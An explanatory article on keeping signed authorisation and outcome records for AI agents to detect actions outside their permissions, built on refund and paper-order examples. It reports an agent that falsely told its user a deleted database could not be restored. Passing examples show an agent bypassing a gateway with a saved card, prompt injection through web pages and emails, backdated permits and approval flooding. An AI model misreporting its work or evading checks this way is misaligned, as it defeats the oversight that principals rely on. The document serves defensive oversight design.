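# Recording what an AI agent may do and what it did, to detect actions outside its permissions

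## The two records and the question each answers

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions and then carries them out through other software, such as by sending messages, editing files or placing orders. People who give work to an agent normally limit what it may do, and may later want to check whether it stayed within those limits. One way to check is to keep paired records. Before each action, a system writes an authorisation record of who may do what, within what limits, and whether the system allowed or refused the request. After the attempt, a system writes an outcome record of what the software sent and what it observed to happen. A reviewer can compare the two to look for out-of-scope actions, which are actions that no valid permission covered when they ran.

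Businesses have long compared documents in this way, but the designs for AI agents are new. Most date from 2026, and many of their authors work for companies that sell related software. An authorisation record may be called a "permit" or a "decision record", and an outcome record may be called a "closure record", a "capsule" or a "receipt".

### An order for printer paper

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to order twenty boxes of printer paper from their usual supplier for under £200. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that follows. The agent passes the instruction and whatever context it has to the language model. The model's output selects a tool, and the agent invokes it, receives the result, and may pass that result to the model for another round. The loop continues until the model or the agent's own logic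 ends it. One order might take a dozen rounds, most of them harmless catalogue searches.

A tool is a function that another system offers to the model. Under the Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name and a description of the values it expects. For example, a tool named "place order" might expect a product, a quantity and an address. A tool call is a request to run the tool with particular values. AG-UI's *Tool calls*, documentation for a protocol between agents and applications, defines it as the agent asking for something to be done, so whoever runs the tool can still decline. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but does not require it.

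The agent acts on behalf of a principal, here the manager or the company she works for. It receives her permission as a grant, which an authority outside the agent's control must issue. On the web, that authority is commonly a server that follows OAuth 2.0, a standard for delegated access. The manager logs in to the server and approves the request. The server then gives the agent a token that identifies the agent, the manager and the access she approved, so the agent never needs her password. Kasselman and colleagues also say that the language model must not see the agent's credentials, because an attacker could plant text in a web page that tricks the model into disclosing them. They do not accept a click on "OK" in the agent's own window as a grant unless the software ties that click to a grant from the authorisation server.

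Every grant has a scope, meaning the limits within which it applies: tools, targets, amounts, recipients, time and purpose. For the paper order these might be the ordering tool, one supplier, £200, the office address, this week, and restocking the printer room. Somebody has to work them out from the manager's sentence, which leaves open whether £200 includes delivery and which supplier is the usual one. Kasselman and colleagues call the task as first stated the agent's "mission", and their draft does not cover how to translate it into permissions. This step is easy to skip. *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, lists as a common misunderstanding the belief that approving a goal also approves any reasonable way of reaching it.

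A gateway is a component between the agent and its tools that allows or refuses each request. When the agent calls the ordering tool, the gateway compares the call with the grant. How well this check limits the agent depends on whether the agent can reach the supplier another way. Bradley B (2026), in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, distinguishes a "fail-closed" deployment, where the component that decides also enforces the decision and the action cannot happen without it, from an "advisory" one, where the system that performs the action may proceed regardless of the decision. If the browser on the agent's machine holds a saved company card, the agent can buy things without sending a request to the gateway. B concedes that a model of this kind covers only systems that request a decision.

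### Four combinations

*An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) proposes a format for outcome records. SCITT is a framework for registering signed statements in a log. Mih separates two questions a reviewer might ask about any action: "was this action permitted?" and "what did the agent actually do?" The answers are independent, which gives four combinations.

| Combination | In the paper order | Trace in an authorisation record | Trace in an ordinary activity log |
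|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised and done | The agent orders twenty boxes for £180 | Request allowed | An order |
| Authorised and not done | The gateway allows the order, but the agent crashes before sending it | Request allowed | Nothing |
| Refused and not done | The agent requests 200 boxes and the gateway refuses | Request refused | Nothing |
| Done without authorisation | The agent buys toner from another shop with the saved card | Nothing, or a refusal | A purchase |

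A reviewer who has only one of the two records can't tell some of these cases apart. In the authorisation records, the order that went through looks the same as the order that never left the machine. The activity log has no entry for either the crash or the refusal. It lists both the proper order and the unauthorised toner order as purchases, and it includes the toner only if it covers the route used to buy it.

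Many deployments lack even an authorisation record and have only a permission setting, a file of rules that mark each tool as "allow", "ask" or "deny". The file describes what would happen to a request but records no events, so a rule that permits orders up to £200 reads the same whether the agent has ordered once, five times or never. The settings also cover less than people tend to assume. According to UT Austin's slides, an agent program's settings govern when an interactive session pauses for approval, and no permission rule applies to traffic from a developer's script that contacts an outside service directly.

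A live check at the moment of action does not ordinarily fill the gap, because it leaves little evidence behind. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) describes the usual sequence: the agent proves its identity, obtains a token, presents it and invokes the service. (WIMSE is a set of standards for identifying software across systems.) Each step produces temporary evidence but no durable signed record of the decision. Kasselman and colleagues require deployments to log authorisation decisions but do not define a format for the evidence.

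Most audit software writes an entry when something happens. B argues that such software cannot represent a permission that nobody used, because an action that never occurs triggers no entry. Better logging of the same kind will not fix this. He proposes recording the decision to grant or refuse permission instead, because a decision exists whether or not anything follows from it. He singles out refusals, which he says are the records people need most often, though they keep them least often.

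Refused orders matter because they are the evidence that the gateway works. A log of only the orders placed would look the same whether the gateway stopped twelve forbidden orders or somebody had switched it off and the agent happened to attempt none. Mih calls a trail of successes alone "survivorship-biased" and also requires a record for every refusal, block, error and timeout. A permission that was granted but never used matters too, because the manager believes that paper is on its way, and the agent may still be able to use the permission next week for an order nobody now wants.

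Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) also argue in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that log entries often capture isolated system events and do not consistently record who delegated the work or what the user intended. The toner purchase, for example, is unremarkable as a log entry.

A permission needs its own record, written before the act, because a permission that first appears in a later record may have been composed to fit the act. A single, fuller record written after the event would hold the right information, since Mih's capsule already has a field for the gateway's decision, but it would not remove this doubt. B makes this point about deadlines, where a time limit with no prior rule behind it cannot be told apart from an excuse written by the party that missed it, and the same reasoning applies to permissions. The agent's own account of its work is weaker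 still. UT Austin's slides state that it is not evidence, after describing an agent that told its user a deleted database could not be recovered when a restore in fact worked.

### Purchase order, delivery note, invoice

Accountants used a similar check long before computers. When a company buys goods, its purchasing department issues a numbered order that states the product, quantity and price. The goods arrive with a delivery note, and somebody in the warehouse counts the boxes against it. The supplier then sends an invoice. Before paying, a clerk compares the order, delivery note and invoice, which is called three-way matching, and holds the payment if they disagree.

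The records can disagree in several ways. If the invoice is for twenty boxes and the warehouse signed for eighteen, the supplier owes two boxes or a credit. An invoice with no purchase order corresponds to an action done without authorisation. A purchase order with no delivery a month later corresponds to an action authorised but not done. The clerk can find this only if the company kept a copy of the order, because the warehouse has no record of goods that never arrived.

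The purchase order corresponds to the authorisation record, and the signed delivery note to the outcome record. The closest match to the invoice is an independent record of the same actions, written by a party that neither the agent nor its operating team controls. For the office agent, that might be the supplier's order history or the bank's card statement, where the toner purchase would appear.

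Three-way matching works against fraud largely because different people produce the documents, so a dishonest buyer needs an accomplice in the warehouse. Paired records of an agent's actions lack that protection if one party controls both. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) defines a "permit" for the decision and a "closure record" for what followed. It allows one operator both to issue the records and to run the log that holds them, and the existing implementation combines the two roles.

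### Digests, signatures, chains and logs

An administrator can often change a database row without leaving a visible mark, so the designs use cryptography to make changes detectable, and four techniques recur among them.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a function computes from data of any length. Mih and Munoz both specify SHA-256, whose digests are always 256 bits long, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing "20 boxes" to "200 boxes" in the data gives an entirely different digest. A record can therefore hold the digest of a confidential document instead of the document itself. But if the data is short or predictable, an attacker can guess it and check each guess against the digest, which is one reason Munoz strips access keys from a request before computing its digest.

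A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer computes the signature from the data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly those data. The check does not show whether the data are true, and a thief who has the private key can produce equally valid signatures.

In a hash chain, each entry's digest also covers the previous entry's digest: hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁), where eₙ is the new entry and H is the digest function. Altering entry 40 changes its digest, so the digest stored for entry 41 no longer matches. The chain's owner could hide the change by recomputing every digest from entry 40 onwards, so Munoz adds signed checkpoints over the latest digests. These expose the change only if somebody else keeps copies.

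An append-only transparency log accepts entries, stores them in a structure from which it cannot remove them without detection, and returns a proof that each entry is included. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) describes such a service for signed statements, and both Mih and Munoz build on it. In SCITT, a "receipt" is the proof of inclusion, but in UT Austin's slides it is the record of what an action did.

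### The standing of an Internet-Draft

Mih, Munoz and B all published their designs as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents submitted for comment to the repository of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, anyone can write one, the opinions in it are the authors' alone, and it has no formal status. A draft lapses after six months at most and, according to its standard preamble, should be cited only as work in progress. The SCITT architecture, by contrast, is published as RFC 9943, in the RFC series that the IETF uses for many of the internet's technical standards.

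An individual draft is one that no IETF working group has adopted, and the IETF does not endorse it. The drafts by Mih, Munoz and B are all individual, as is the auditing architecture by Kuehlewind and Birkholz, revised in September 2026. A draft's header may show the working group and status its author hopes for. Mih's names the SCITT group and gives "Standards Track" as the intended status, but the IETF's tracker lists the draft as individual and leaves the intended status blank.

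The WIMSE working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, among others. By September 2026, a group document named draft-ietf-wimse-aims had replaced it. The IETF gives adopted drafts names that begin with "draft-ietf" and the group's name, while an individual draft's name typically includes its author's surname. Adoption means only that the group has agreed to work on the text.

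Drafts also change quickly. Mih's was at revision 02 in July 2026 and at revision 06 by late November. A "must" in a draft does not oblige any deployed product to comply, including the author's own. Munoz's July revision requires a particular signature format for SCITT permits, then notes that the reference implementation, from his company Keel API, does not yet produce it.

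## Writing the authorisation record before the action

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent to "deal with the refunds". An hour later, the agent requests a £45 payment through the gateway to the customer who placed order 1182. The gateway checks the request and writes its decision in an authorisation record before anything reaches the payment company. If a dispute arises months later, a reviewer will have to work out from that record what the gateway allowed and on whose authority. For anything missing from the record, the reviewer will have to rely on what the people who run the agent say.

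### The fields of a Permit

The Permit that Munoz defines is a good example of an authorisation record because each Permit covers a single request. It is a JSON object, a list of named values in plain text. At minimum it has an identifier, a project, a decision, a subject, a resource, an action, a policy with its version, two digests of the request and a creation time. In Munoz's sample, a policy allows an agent called x123 to call a language model on 14 May 2026.

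The subject identifies whom the decision concerns. Without it, a reviewer can't tell which of the shop's agents asked for the refund, or which grant to check the request against. But the minimum fields include only one subject, and a reviewer needs to know both the agent and the principal. The subject in Munoz's example is the agent, and no field names a person, so if the shop owner and her assistant can both give the agent work, the record doesn't show which of them did. Munoz's companion draft on WIMSE lists Kasselman and colleagues' minimum audit fields, which include the agent's identifier and, separately, the user or system for which it acts.

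The action and the resource show what the agent asked to do and to what. Without the action, a reviewer can't tell a refund from a harmless look-up of the order. These labels can be too coarse. A Permit that allows "create refund" on "payments" leaves out the order number and the amount, which appear only in the request. The Permit holds a digest of the request, not its text, so the reviewer must obtain the text from somewhere else.

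Limits are optional in a Permit. Omitting them may not matter much for a single request, because the digest already fixes the exact refund. It matters when the reviewer wants to know whether the gateway decided correctly, because a record that the gateway allowed £45 does not show whether it would also have allowed £4,500. Munoz's reference software signs a fixed set of fields, so a shop that adds a £60 limit should check that the signature covers it.

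The policy is the set of rules that the gateway applied, and its version matters because rules change. If the owner raised the limit from £30 to £60 on Tuesday, a £45 refund broke the rules on Monday but not on Wednesday. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a preprint about a gateway from the company Faramesh Labs, traces one email request through several decisions. The gateway holds the email for human approval under version 12 of the policy and refuses it under a stricter policy. It also refuses when the state of the surrounding system has changed, so each of Fatmi's records includes a digest of that state. Munoz's minimum has no such field. If the shop allows ten refunds a day, a reviewer also needs to know how many the agent had already made. The version number is useful only if somebody has kept the text of that version.

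The decision in a Permit is "allow", "deny" or "challenge". Without this field, the record shows only that the agent asked to act. Munoz does not define "challenge", which in access control usually means a demand for further proof or approval. A reviewer who finds a challenge followed by a refund therefore needs a second record that shows who resolved the challenge and how.

A Permit has a creation time, but its minimum fields don't include an expiry time. Suppose the gateway allows the refund late on Friday, but the payment company's system is down. The agent tries again on Monday, after the shop has sent the customer a replacement. The creation time isn't enough to determine whether Friday's permission still applied. The risk of acting on an outdated permission is greatest where the gateway only issues a decision and the agent's software sends the request itself, which Munoz also supports.

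The last field is the digest of the request. Without it, a Permit for "a refund" would match every refund the agent made that afternoon, including one to the wrong customer.

### A record that the user signs

The gateway's operator signs the Permit, so a dishonest operator could sign one for something the shop owner never wanted. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) has the user sign instead. Nelson works for Authproof, which offers a hosted version of the protocol, and his design is an individual Internet-Draft. He argues that a user's permission today is often just a chat message or a ticked box, and that the operator holds the only record of it.

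In his procedure, the operator shows the user the instructions it will give the agent, a proposed scope, a list of prohibitions and a time window. The user reviews these and signs them with a private key. The signed document, called a Delegation Receipt, goes to an append-only log, which adds a timestamp. The agent may not begin until the log has confirmed the entry. The receipt includes a digest of the operator's instructions, so a reviewer can tell whether the operator changed them after the user signed.

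A Delegation Receipt has an expiry time and a list of allowed operations, both of which the minimum Permit lacks. It can't contain a digest of the £45 request, because the user signs it before the agent has proposed any refund. A careful deployment would keep both records. The receipt shows that the owner permitted refunds until five o'clock, but not whether the gateway ever examined order 1182. The Permit shows that the gateway allowed that refund, but a reviewer without the receipt has to trust the operator that the owner had permitted refunds at all. *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026), another vendor's draft, treats delegation receipts and permit receipts as separate kinds of evidence and proposes a way to combine them.

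The user's signature does not show that she read or understood the terms. Nelson recommends keeping the key in secure hardware, where it is hard to steal. But the operator designs the screen on which she reviews the terms, and her signature would be valid even if the summary on that screen misled her.

### Intent, authority and scope

An agent gets authority only from a grant, and only within that grant's scope. Intent, which is what somebody is trying to achieve, gives it none. People often confuse intent, grant and scope, and a record that doesn't separate them can make an unauthorised action look authorised.

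Suppose the agent adds to its request that the customer has waited three weeks and the owner would want this settled. This may be true, but the claim comes from the agent under review, and its language model may have picked it up from the customer's own email. If the gateway relaxed a limit because of it, the agent could widen its permissions by writing a more persuasive reason, and any customer who knew what to put in an email could widen them too.

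The gateway can still record the agent's reason, as long as the record labels it as the agent's statement. Keeping the principal's own words is probably more useful. *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), an Internet-Draft, lets an agent include a reference to the user's original prompt in its authorisation request. The authorisation server can show the user that prompt when requesting consent, and can put the reference into the resulting token for later audit. A reviewer can then compare a prompt such as "deal with the refunds" with the limits derived from it.

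A click on "OK" in the agent's window does not itself authorise an action, because the agent's own software draws the window and reports the click. That software could display £45 and send a request for £450, or report a click that never happened. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require a grant to back the click. The gateway can check a grant from a separate server without relying on the agent.

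An authorisation record should therefore identify the grant, since an entry such as "user confirmed: yes" proves very little. Munoz allows a Permit to refer to the agent's OAuth token but does not require it, so a Permit can be complete by his definition even if a reviewer cannot find the grant behind it.

### Turning "deal with the refunds" into limits

Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn the owner's instruction into a scope before the agent requests authorisation. If the agent does this planning, it drafts its own limits, so a person should approve those limits or write them instead.

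Nelson forbids natural language in the scope of a Delegation Receipt. Each entry must pair an operation with a resource, such as "read" and "email", because a phrase like "manage email" does not specify which operations it permits. These pairs are still too coarse for refunds, since "create" and "refund" would permit a refund of any size to anyone. His data format optionally allows finer constraints, but he does not mention them in his list of fifteen checks on each action.

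The shop owner might write something like this:

| Limit | A version that a reviewer can test | What the reviewer compares with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and action | "Create refund" in the payments tool, and nothing else | The tool and action in the request |
| Target | The 31 orders on the returns list of 5 October | A saved copy of the list |
| Amount | No more than the customer paid, and never above £60 | The order and the request |
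| Recipient | The card that paid for the order | The payment company's record |
| Number | One refund per order | Every refund made on that order |
| Time | 09:00 to 17:00 on 5 October | The time of the attempt |
| Purpose | To compensate customers whose goods arrived faulty | No single record |

Two reviewers with the same documents should agree on every row except the last, the purpose. The owner can turn part of the purpose into a test, for example by requiring that the warehouse has marked the goods as returned and faulty. That only tests what the warehouse entered, so a customer who dropped the kettle himself would still get a refund. A customer who hid instructions to the agent in an email would also get one, provided his order was on the list.

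Nelson accepts that his protocol leaves this kind of gap. A user who authorises "write to calendar" may not want the agent to delete every existing event. One of his partial remedies is an optional list of trusted sources for instructions, such as the user. An action labelled as coming from an untrusted source fails this check, but an action with no source label passes.

Even a scope without any natural language can be ambiguous. Nelson's sample receipt allows the agent to write to a calendar but also includes the prohibition "deny:write:*", where the asterisk stands for every resource. According to his explanation of the default prohibitions, this one applies only to resources that the receipt does not list as allowed, so the agent may write to the calendar. But his step-by-step algorithm refuses any action that matches a prohibition, including writing to the calendar. Two reviewers following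 the same draft could therefore reach opposite verdicts. Before relying on a scope, its writer should test it on sample requests, including some it should refuse.

Nelson also proposes a way to spare users from writing the scope from scratch. He argues that people who must define it in advance either grant too much, or grant too little and then keep widening it in frustration. In his "scope discovery", the agent first does the task in a sandbox with invented data, where its actions have no real effect. The software lists each operation the agent tried and flags risky ones, such as payments and deletions. The user then edits and signs the list.

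This would probably reveal permissions the owner forgot the agent would need. But the list shows what the agent did, which may differ from what it should do. If the agent opened every customer's address for no good reason, that access goes into the draft and stays there unless somebody removes it. Nelson also describes a guided mode that observes, approves and finalises the scope in a single step, without manual review, so anything the agent did while being observed becomes permitted.

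### Why Faramesh leaves intent out

Fatmi excludes from Faramesh's guarantees "intent correctness", meaning whether the action is what the person really wanted. He says enforcing it would break other guarantees, including that the gateway always gives the same answer to the same request and that a reviewer can replay a decision later.

His gateway first rewrites each request in a standard form, so that requests that differ only in field order produce the same digest. It then bases its decision on the action, the policy and the state of the system, and must reach the same decision whenever these three inputs are the same. In a test on one laptop-class computer, all 10,000 repetitions gave the same digest.

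Suppose the gateway also had to decide whether the shop owner would want order 1182 refunded. A person or a language model would have to interpret her sentence, and either might answer yes one day and no the next. A reviewer who repeated the decision and got a different answer could not tell whether the gateway had made a mistake.

This seems a good reason to keep the judgement of intent out of the automatic check, but not to leave intent unjudged. The gateway can hold a request for a person to review, then record the answer as one more input to the decision. Because Fatmi excludes the judgement of intent, his gateway can work as designed and still allow a refund that nobody wanted.

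### Approval for each action or for a batch

The owner could approve all 31 refunds one at a time, or approve the list once. Individual approval lets her judge each refund's purpose, which none of the automatic checks can do. For example, she can see that the customer with order 1182 has claimed for a faulty kettle three times this year. It also leaves clearer evidence. Schrock describes human-authorisation receipts as showing that a named, accountable person approved a specific action.

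An agent can request approval much faster than a person can read the requests. Fatmi's prototype processed 7,800 actions a minute with a single worker, and he argues that manual approval cannot cover every action. The owner may stop reading requests after only 31 in a row.

Under Nelson's protocol, an agent that needs to do something outside its receipt may pause and ask the user to sign a "micro-receipt" for that one action. Nelson warns that a malicious operator could exploit this by sending many requests in quick succession until the user approves them without proper review, and compares it to attacks that flood people with login prompts. He recommends a minimum interval between requests, but gives no measurements of how quickly people stop paying attention or how long the interval should be. Signatures don't protect against this attack, because a careless approval produces the same valid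 record as a careful one.

If the agent repeats an identical request while the first is still waiting for approval, the owner should not have to answer twice. In Fatmi's stress test, 500 identical requests waited for one human approval, and all 500 received the same result.

An owner who approves a batch of actions makes one decision, to which she can give her full attention. She keeps more control if the batch is closed, meaning that every action in it is fixed before she signs, as in "the 31 refunds on this list, £1,204 in total". An open permission such as "all refunds this week" also covers requests that do not exist yet, and it remains valid if the agent reads a malicious email on Wednesday and starts to follow its instructions.

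For routine work, a closed batch with limits on each item is usually the better choice. The owner can keep individual approval for exceptions, such as a refund above £60, a different card or an order that is not on the list. These should be few enough that she will read them. The authorisation record for each refund should show which kind of approval it had. If it contains only "allow", a reviewer can't tell whether the owner looked at order 1182 individually or approved it as one line among 31.

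### Recording refusals

Suppose the agent requests a £450 refund on order 1182 and the gateway refuses. The refusal needs a signed record as much as an approval does. If a £450 refund later appears on the shop's bank statement, the record shows that the gateway had refused it. Without the record, the operator could claim that the gateway never received the request.

The operator may also want to change the history, for example to hide a run of refusals that makes its agent look unreliable, or to turn a refusal into an approval after a payment has gone wrong. A signature exposes such an edit only if the operator does not control the signing key, and it does not prevent the operator from deleting the whole record.

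Munoz uses the same Permit format for refusals and approvals, but requires an outcome record only for certain approved requests. For a refused request, the Permit may be the only evidence that the agent made it. If the Permit contains only a digest of the request, a reviewer can't find out what the agent tried to do unless the gateway or the agent's operator keeps the text, because the payment company never received the request.

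Nelson requires more detail in the log entry for a refusal, which must contain the full context of the call, a code for the reason and the session's current risk score. The code lets a reviewer distinguish an agent that asked for something forbidden from one whose permission had just expired. The full context may include customers' personal details, so the shop would have to restrict who can read it.

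Nelson also regards a change in the pattern of refusals as an early sign of attack, because he expects an agent following planted instructions to request new kinds of action and test the limits of its scope. This is plausible, but he provides no data. A badly written scope would also cause a burst of refusals. Under the stricter reading of his sample receipt, for example, an agent doing its job would be refused every time it tried to write to the calendar.

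## Tying the authorisation to the action and proving it came first

The Permit for order 1182 contains a digest of the £45 refund request. A reviewer can use it to check whether the software sent the request that the gateway allowed. A matching digest does not show that the gateway allowed the refund before the money moved, because somebody could write a matching approval afterwards. The reviewer needs separate evidence that the approval came first, and even an earlier approval may no longer apply by the time the refund goes out.

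### From a request to a digest

Before computing the digest, the gateway puts the request in canonical form, the kind of standard rewriting that Faramesh also does, so that field order and extra spaces make no difference. Suppose the agent's software produces this:

```
{
  "order": "1182",
  "currency": "GBP",
  "amount": 45,
  "send_to": "original card",
  "api_key": "k-7Q2x",
  "idempotency_key": "try-1",
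  "trace_id": "a91f"
}
```

The procedure that Munoz specifies starts by removing fields that change from one attempt to the next, such as trace numbers, timestamps and idempotency keys. An idempotency key is a label by which the receiving system recognises a repeated request, so that it doesn't pay twice. The procedure also removes credentials such as the API key, the password with which the shop's software identifies itself. It then sorts the remaining fields by name, deletes the spaces between them and encodes the text as bytes:

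```
{"amount":45,"currency":"GBP","order":"1182","send_to":"original card"}
```

The gateway computes the SHA-256 digest of this line and puts it in the Permit. The outcome record should contain a digest of the request that was sent, computed the same way. If something changed 45 to 450 on the way, the two digests would differ.

| Difference from the request above | Digest |
|---|---|
| Fields in another order, or extra spaces | Same |
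| Amount of 450 | Different |
| Another card in "send_to" | Different |
| Idempotency key "try-2" | Same |
| Another API key | Same |

Identical requests sometimes look different in canonical form. One program may write the amount as 45 and another as 45.0, and Munoz warns of similar trouble with Unicode text. RFC 8785, a standard for canonical JSON, prescribes one way to write each number. Older versions of Munoz's software follow it loosely and newer ones strictly, so a reviewer who recomputes a digest has to know which version produced it.

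The opposite error, in which two different requests match, is worse because the reviewer gets no warning. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes software that records decisions about what the coding agents Claude Code and Codex may do. Its adapter for Codex accepted a command as a list of arguments and joined them with spaces before computing the digest. Zhou gave it two versions of a printing command, one with the single argument "a b" and one with the two arguments "a" and "b". Run directly, the first prints "a b" and the second prints "ab", but both had the same digest. Zhou wrote these inputs by hand and did not show that Codex would produce them or that an attacker could exploit the flaw. The digest function worked correctly, but the adapter had already discarded the difference between the commands, so no later check of the records could recover it.

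A design that rewrites requests more heavily has more chances to make this mistake. In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026), of the company Accentrust, want one policy to cover an action whether the agent clicks a button, types a command or calls another program. They translate each request into a description of its effect, including the operation, the recipient and the quantity. Digests of the raw requests wouldn't work because a click and a command have no text in common. Their tests caught all 720 deliberately broken versions of the translation, but covered only 60 routes listed in advance.

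### What the removed fields leave unprotected

Munoz removes the changing fields so that a retry has the same digest as the first attempt. If the connection fails after the software requests a refund with the idempotency key "try-1", the software may send the request again. The payment company recognises the repeat if the key is the same, but may pay the customer a second time if the key is now "try-2". Both requests match the same Permit, so a reviewer who compares only digests would accept two £45 refunds on one permission. Munoz's sample Permit also holds the key in its own field, which would help if the outcome record held it too, but his list of minimum fields doesn't include it.

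Removing credentials before computing the digests prevents anyone from guessing them, but the API key can determine which account pays. A shop with two brands, each with its own account at the payment company, could refund a customer from the wrong account and the digests would still match.

The digest also covers only the body of the request, not the web address the software sends it to. The same body might move real money at one address and none at a test address. The software could also remove a field that belongs to the action. For example, if it removes every field named "timestamp", it might remove one that sets a payment date. A separate specification from Munoz's company lists exactly which fields are removed, so anyone who uses the format should check that list against their own requests.

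A deployment can close much of this gap by recording the account number, the destination and the idempotency key separately, since none of them needs to be secret. Someone with the digest could still use it to guess the rest of a short request, such as the refund amount. Where this matters, Munoz recommends including a secret key or random data when computing the digest. The reviewer then needs that key or data as well.

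### A digest copied from one record to the other

In the introduction to his draft, Munoz claims that any third party can detect a change to the request between authorisation and sending. The draft's security section describes a weaker guarantee. When the reference implementation writes the outcome record, it copies the digest from the Permit instead of computing one from what it sent.

The two digests are then equal whatever the software sent. If a fault changed £45 to £450 after the gateway computed the first digest, the outcome record would still contain the digest of the £45 request, so the comparison that Munoz requires every verifier to make would succeed.

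In this implementation, equal digests show that the two signed records refer to the same authorised request, so a reviewer can tell if somebody later replaces one of them with a record from another refund. Munoz accepts that equal digests don't show what the software sent.

A separate check at dispatch is meant to catch the altered amount. When the gateway itself sends a request, it compares the bytes about to go out with the authorised digest and stops the request if they differ. This is the more useful protection because it would prevent the £450 refund, not just reveal it. But the check produces no signed record of its own, so a reviewer who has only the Permit and the outcome record must trust that the operator was running the check and that it worked.

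This check is missing when the agent's software sends the request with its own credentials. The gateway then never handles the outgoing bytes, and the recorded outcome is whatever the caller reports. Keel's software labels these cases "caller_report_unverified", and a reviewer should look for that label before relying on a match.

The same limit applies to designs with more elaborate cryptography. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof can establish that a request satisfies the policy, but it can't control what the agent does afterwards. The paper therefore calls for further evidence, such as verifiable execution receipts or attestation from trusted hardware.

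A verifier also has to compare more than the digests. Zhou created validly signed receipts, each with one detail that contradicted the supporting log entry or was missing from it. The verifier wrongly accepted five, including one with the wrong decision and one with the wrong tool. It had checked the signature and several digests, but had not compared every copied field with the original. Once Zhou added the missing comparisons, the verifier gave the right answer in all 13 test cases.

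### Agreement does not establish order

Suppose the agent refunds the customer at 14:00 without asking the gateway. The operator notices at 14:20, writes a Permit for the same £45 request, backdates it to 13:59 and signs it. The digests match and the signatures are valid. B calls this agreement correspondence, as distinct from precedence, which is proof that the decision came before the action. Putting the Permit in a hash chain would not supply that proof, because the chain orders only its own entries and the payment is not one of them.

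What the operator's signature proves also depends on when it was made. A signature made at the time of the decision is evidence of what the gateway decided, while one made only when an auditor asks for the records is evidence of what the database contained on that day. B requires each record to state which of these its signature means.

CATP runs on the same machine as the agent. It saves each decision to disk before it gives the agent permission to continue, and blocks the action if it can't save. When Zhou tested this by making the storage read-only, CATP refused the action. Checking and saving added about 85 milliseconds to a typical call on his computer. An honest operator will therefore have a decision on file before each action that CATP checks. Zhou accepts that the evidence is weaker for an outsider, since neither a timestamp nor a signature proves the order of events on a machine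 the outsider doesn't trust.

### A value that the action must use up

B describes two ways to prove to somebody who doesn't trust the operator that the authorisation came before the action. In one, which he calls the causal route, the gateway creates an unpredictable value when it makes its decision, and the system that performs the action won't act without it. For example, if a payment company's record of a refund contains the value, the company can't have paid the refund before the value existed, even if the clocks involved are wrong.

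However, a random number would not stop a dishonest operator, who could generate it, send it with the refund, and write an approval containing it afterwards. The payment company's record would prove that the number existed by the time of the refund, but not that the approval did. To rule this out, the value should depend on the contents of the approval. It could be the digest of a signed authorisation record that includes some random data, because nobody can compute that digest until the record is complete. B doesn't state this requirement, although he warns that an attacker who controls how the values are created can produce convincing forgeries.

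Adding the value to the refund request would normally change the request's digest, which the authorisation record already contains. Under Munoz's rules, the gateway could avoid this by sending the value as the idempotency key, which the digest doesn't cover. The payment company would then hold a value that only the finished approval could have produced. It could also use the value to recognise a retry, which would prevent the double refund described above for as long as the company keeps the key.

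Each value must work only once, or a single approval would seem to prove that any number of refunds were approved beforehand. This requires a list of used values, checked so that two simultaneous requests with the same value can't both pass. *aiAuthZ* (2026) does this for messages from users. Its gateway looks up and stores each value in a single operation that succeeds only if the value is new, and it rejects any message whose timestamp is more than 300 seconds off. The approval must also cover the value. Otherwise, as *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* points out, an attacker could attach a fresh value to an old proof.

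Single-use values can still fail if the gateway issues a second one for the same confirmation. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The agent receives a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the reply is lost, so the agent doesn't know the money has gone and asks again. A system that records only which tokens have been used then issues a new one, and the same confirmation authorises a second $500 transfer.

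The proposed remedy is to keep a lasting record of each confirmation, stating the exact action and how many times it may happen. A repeat request for the same action under the same confirmation returns the existing record instead of creating a new permission. Before the agent acts, the system marks the permission as in use, and it can do this for only one of several simultaneous requests. After a crash, the software retries with the same idempotency key.

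Xu and colleagues ran models from three families through 282 high-risk actions with uncertain results, 10,152 runs in all, and found that the models frequently repeated the call. Systems that tracked only tokens allowed the repeats. Their own system prevented them, but so did an ordinary server database with the same records, so the protection comes from keeping a record of the confirmation, not from the token's design. It also depends on the payment company honouring the idempotency key. If the company ignores the key, the system can limit how often it permits a refund but can't guarantee that the customer receives only one.

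Zhu and Wang also tie each approval to one way of performing the action. If the agent gets approval to click a button and then tries to use it on the command line, the system cancels the approval and the agent must ask again. This applies even if the policy allows both routes, because they can have different default settings and the first approval took account of only one route's settings.

A used value shows the order of events but not how much time passed between them. A value that the gateway creates on Monday and the agent uses on Friday passes the same test as one used within a second. B therefore requires a stated period during which the value can be used, derived from a rule fixed in advance. In Saha (2026), an approval can similarly expire and need another evaluation, whereas some other designs record a single yes or no.

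The causal route also depends on the system that carries out the action rejecting any request without a value. If the payment company accepts refunds without one, the agent can still make a refund that nobody approved. The reviewer can prove that the authorisation came first for refunds that carry a value, but has to treat the others as unproven.

### Timestamps on both sides

The other method relies on clocks that the operator doesn't control. An outside timestamping service receives a record's digest and returns a signed statement of the time. This proves that the record existed by then, but not that the refund happened later.

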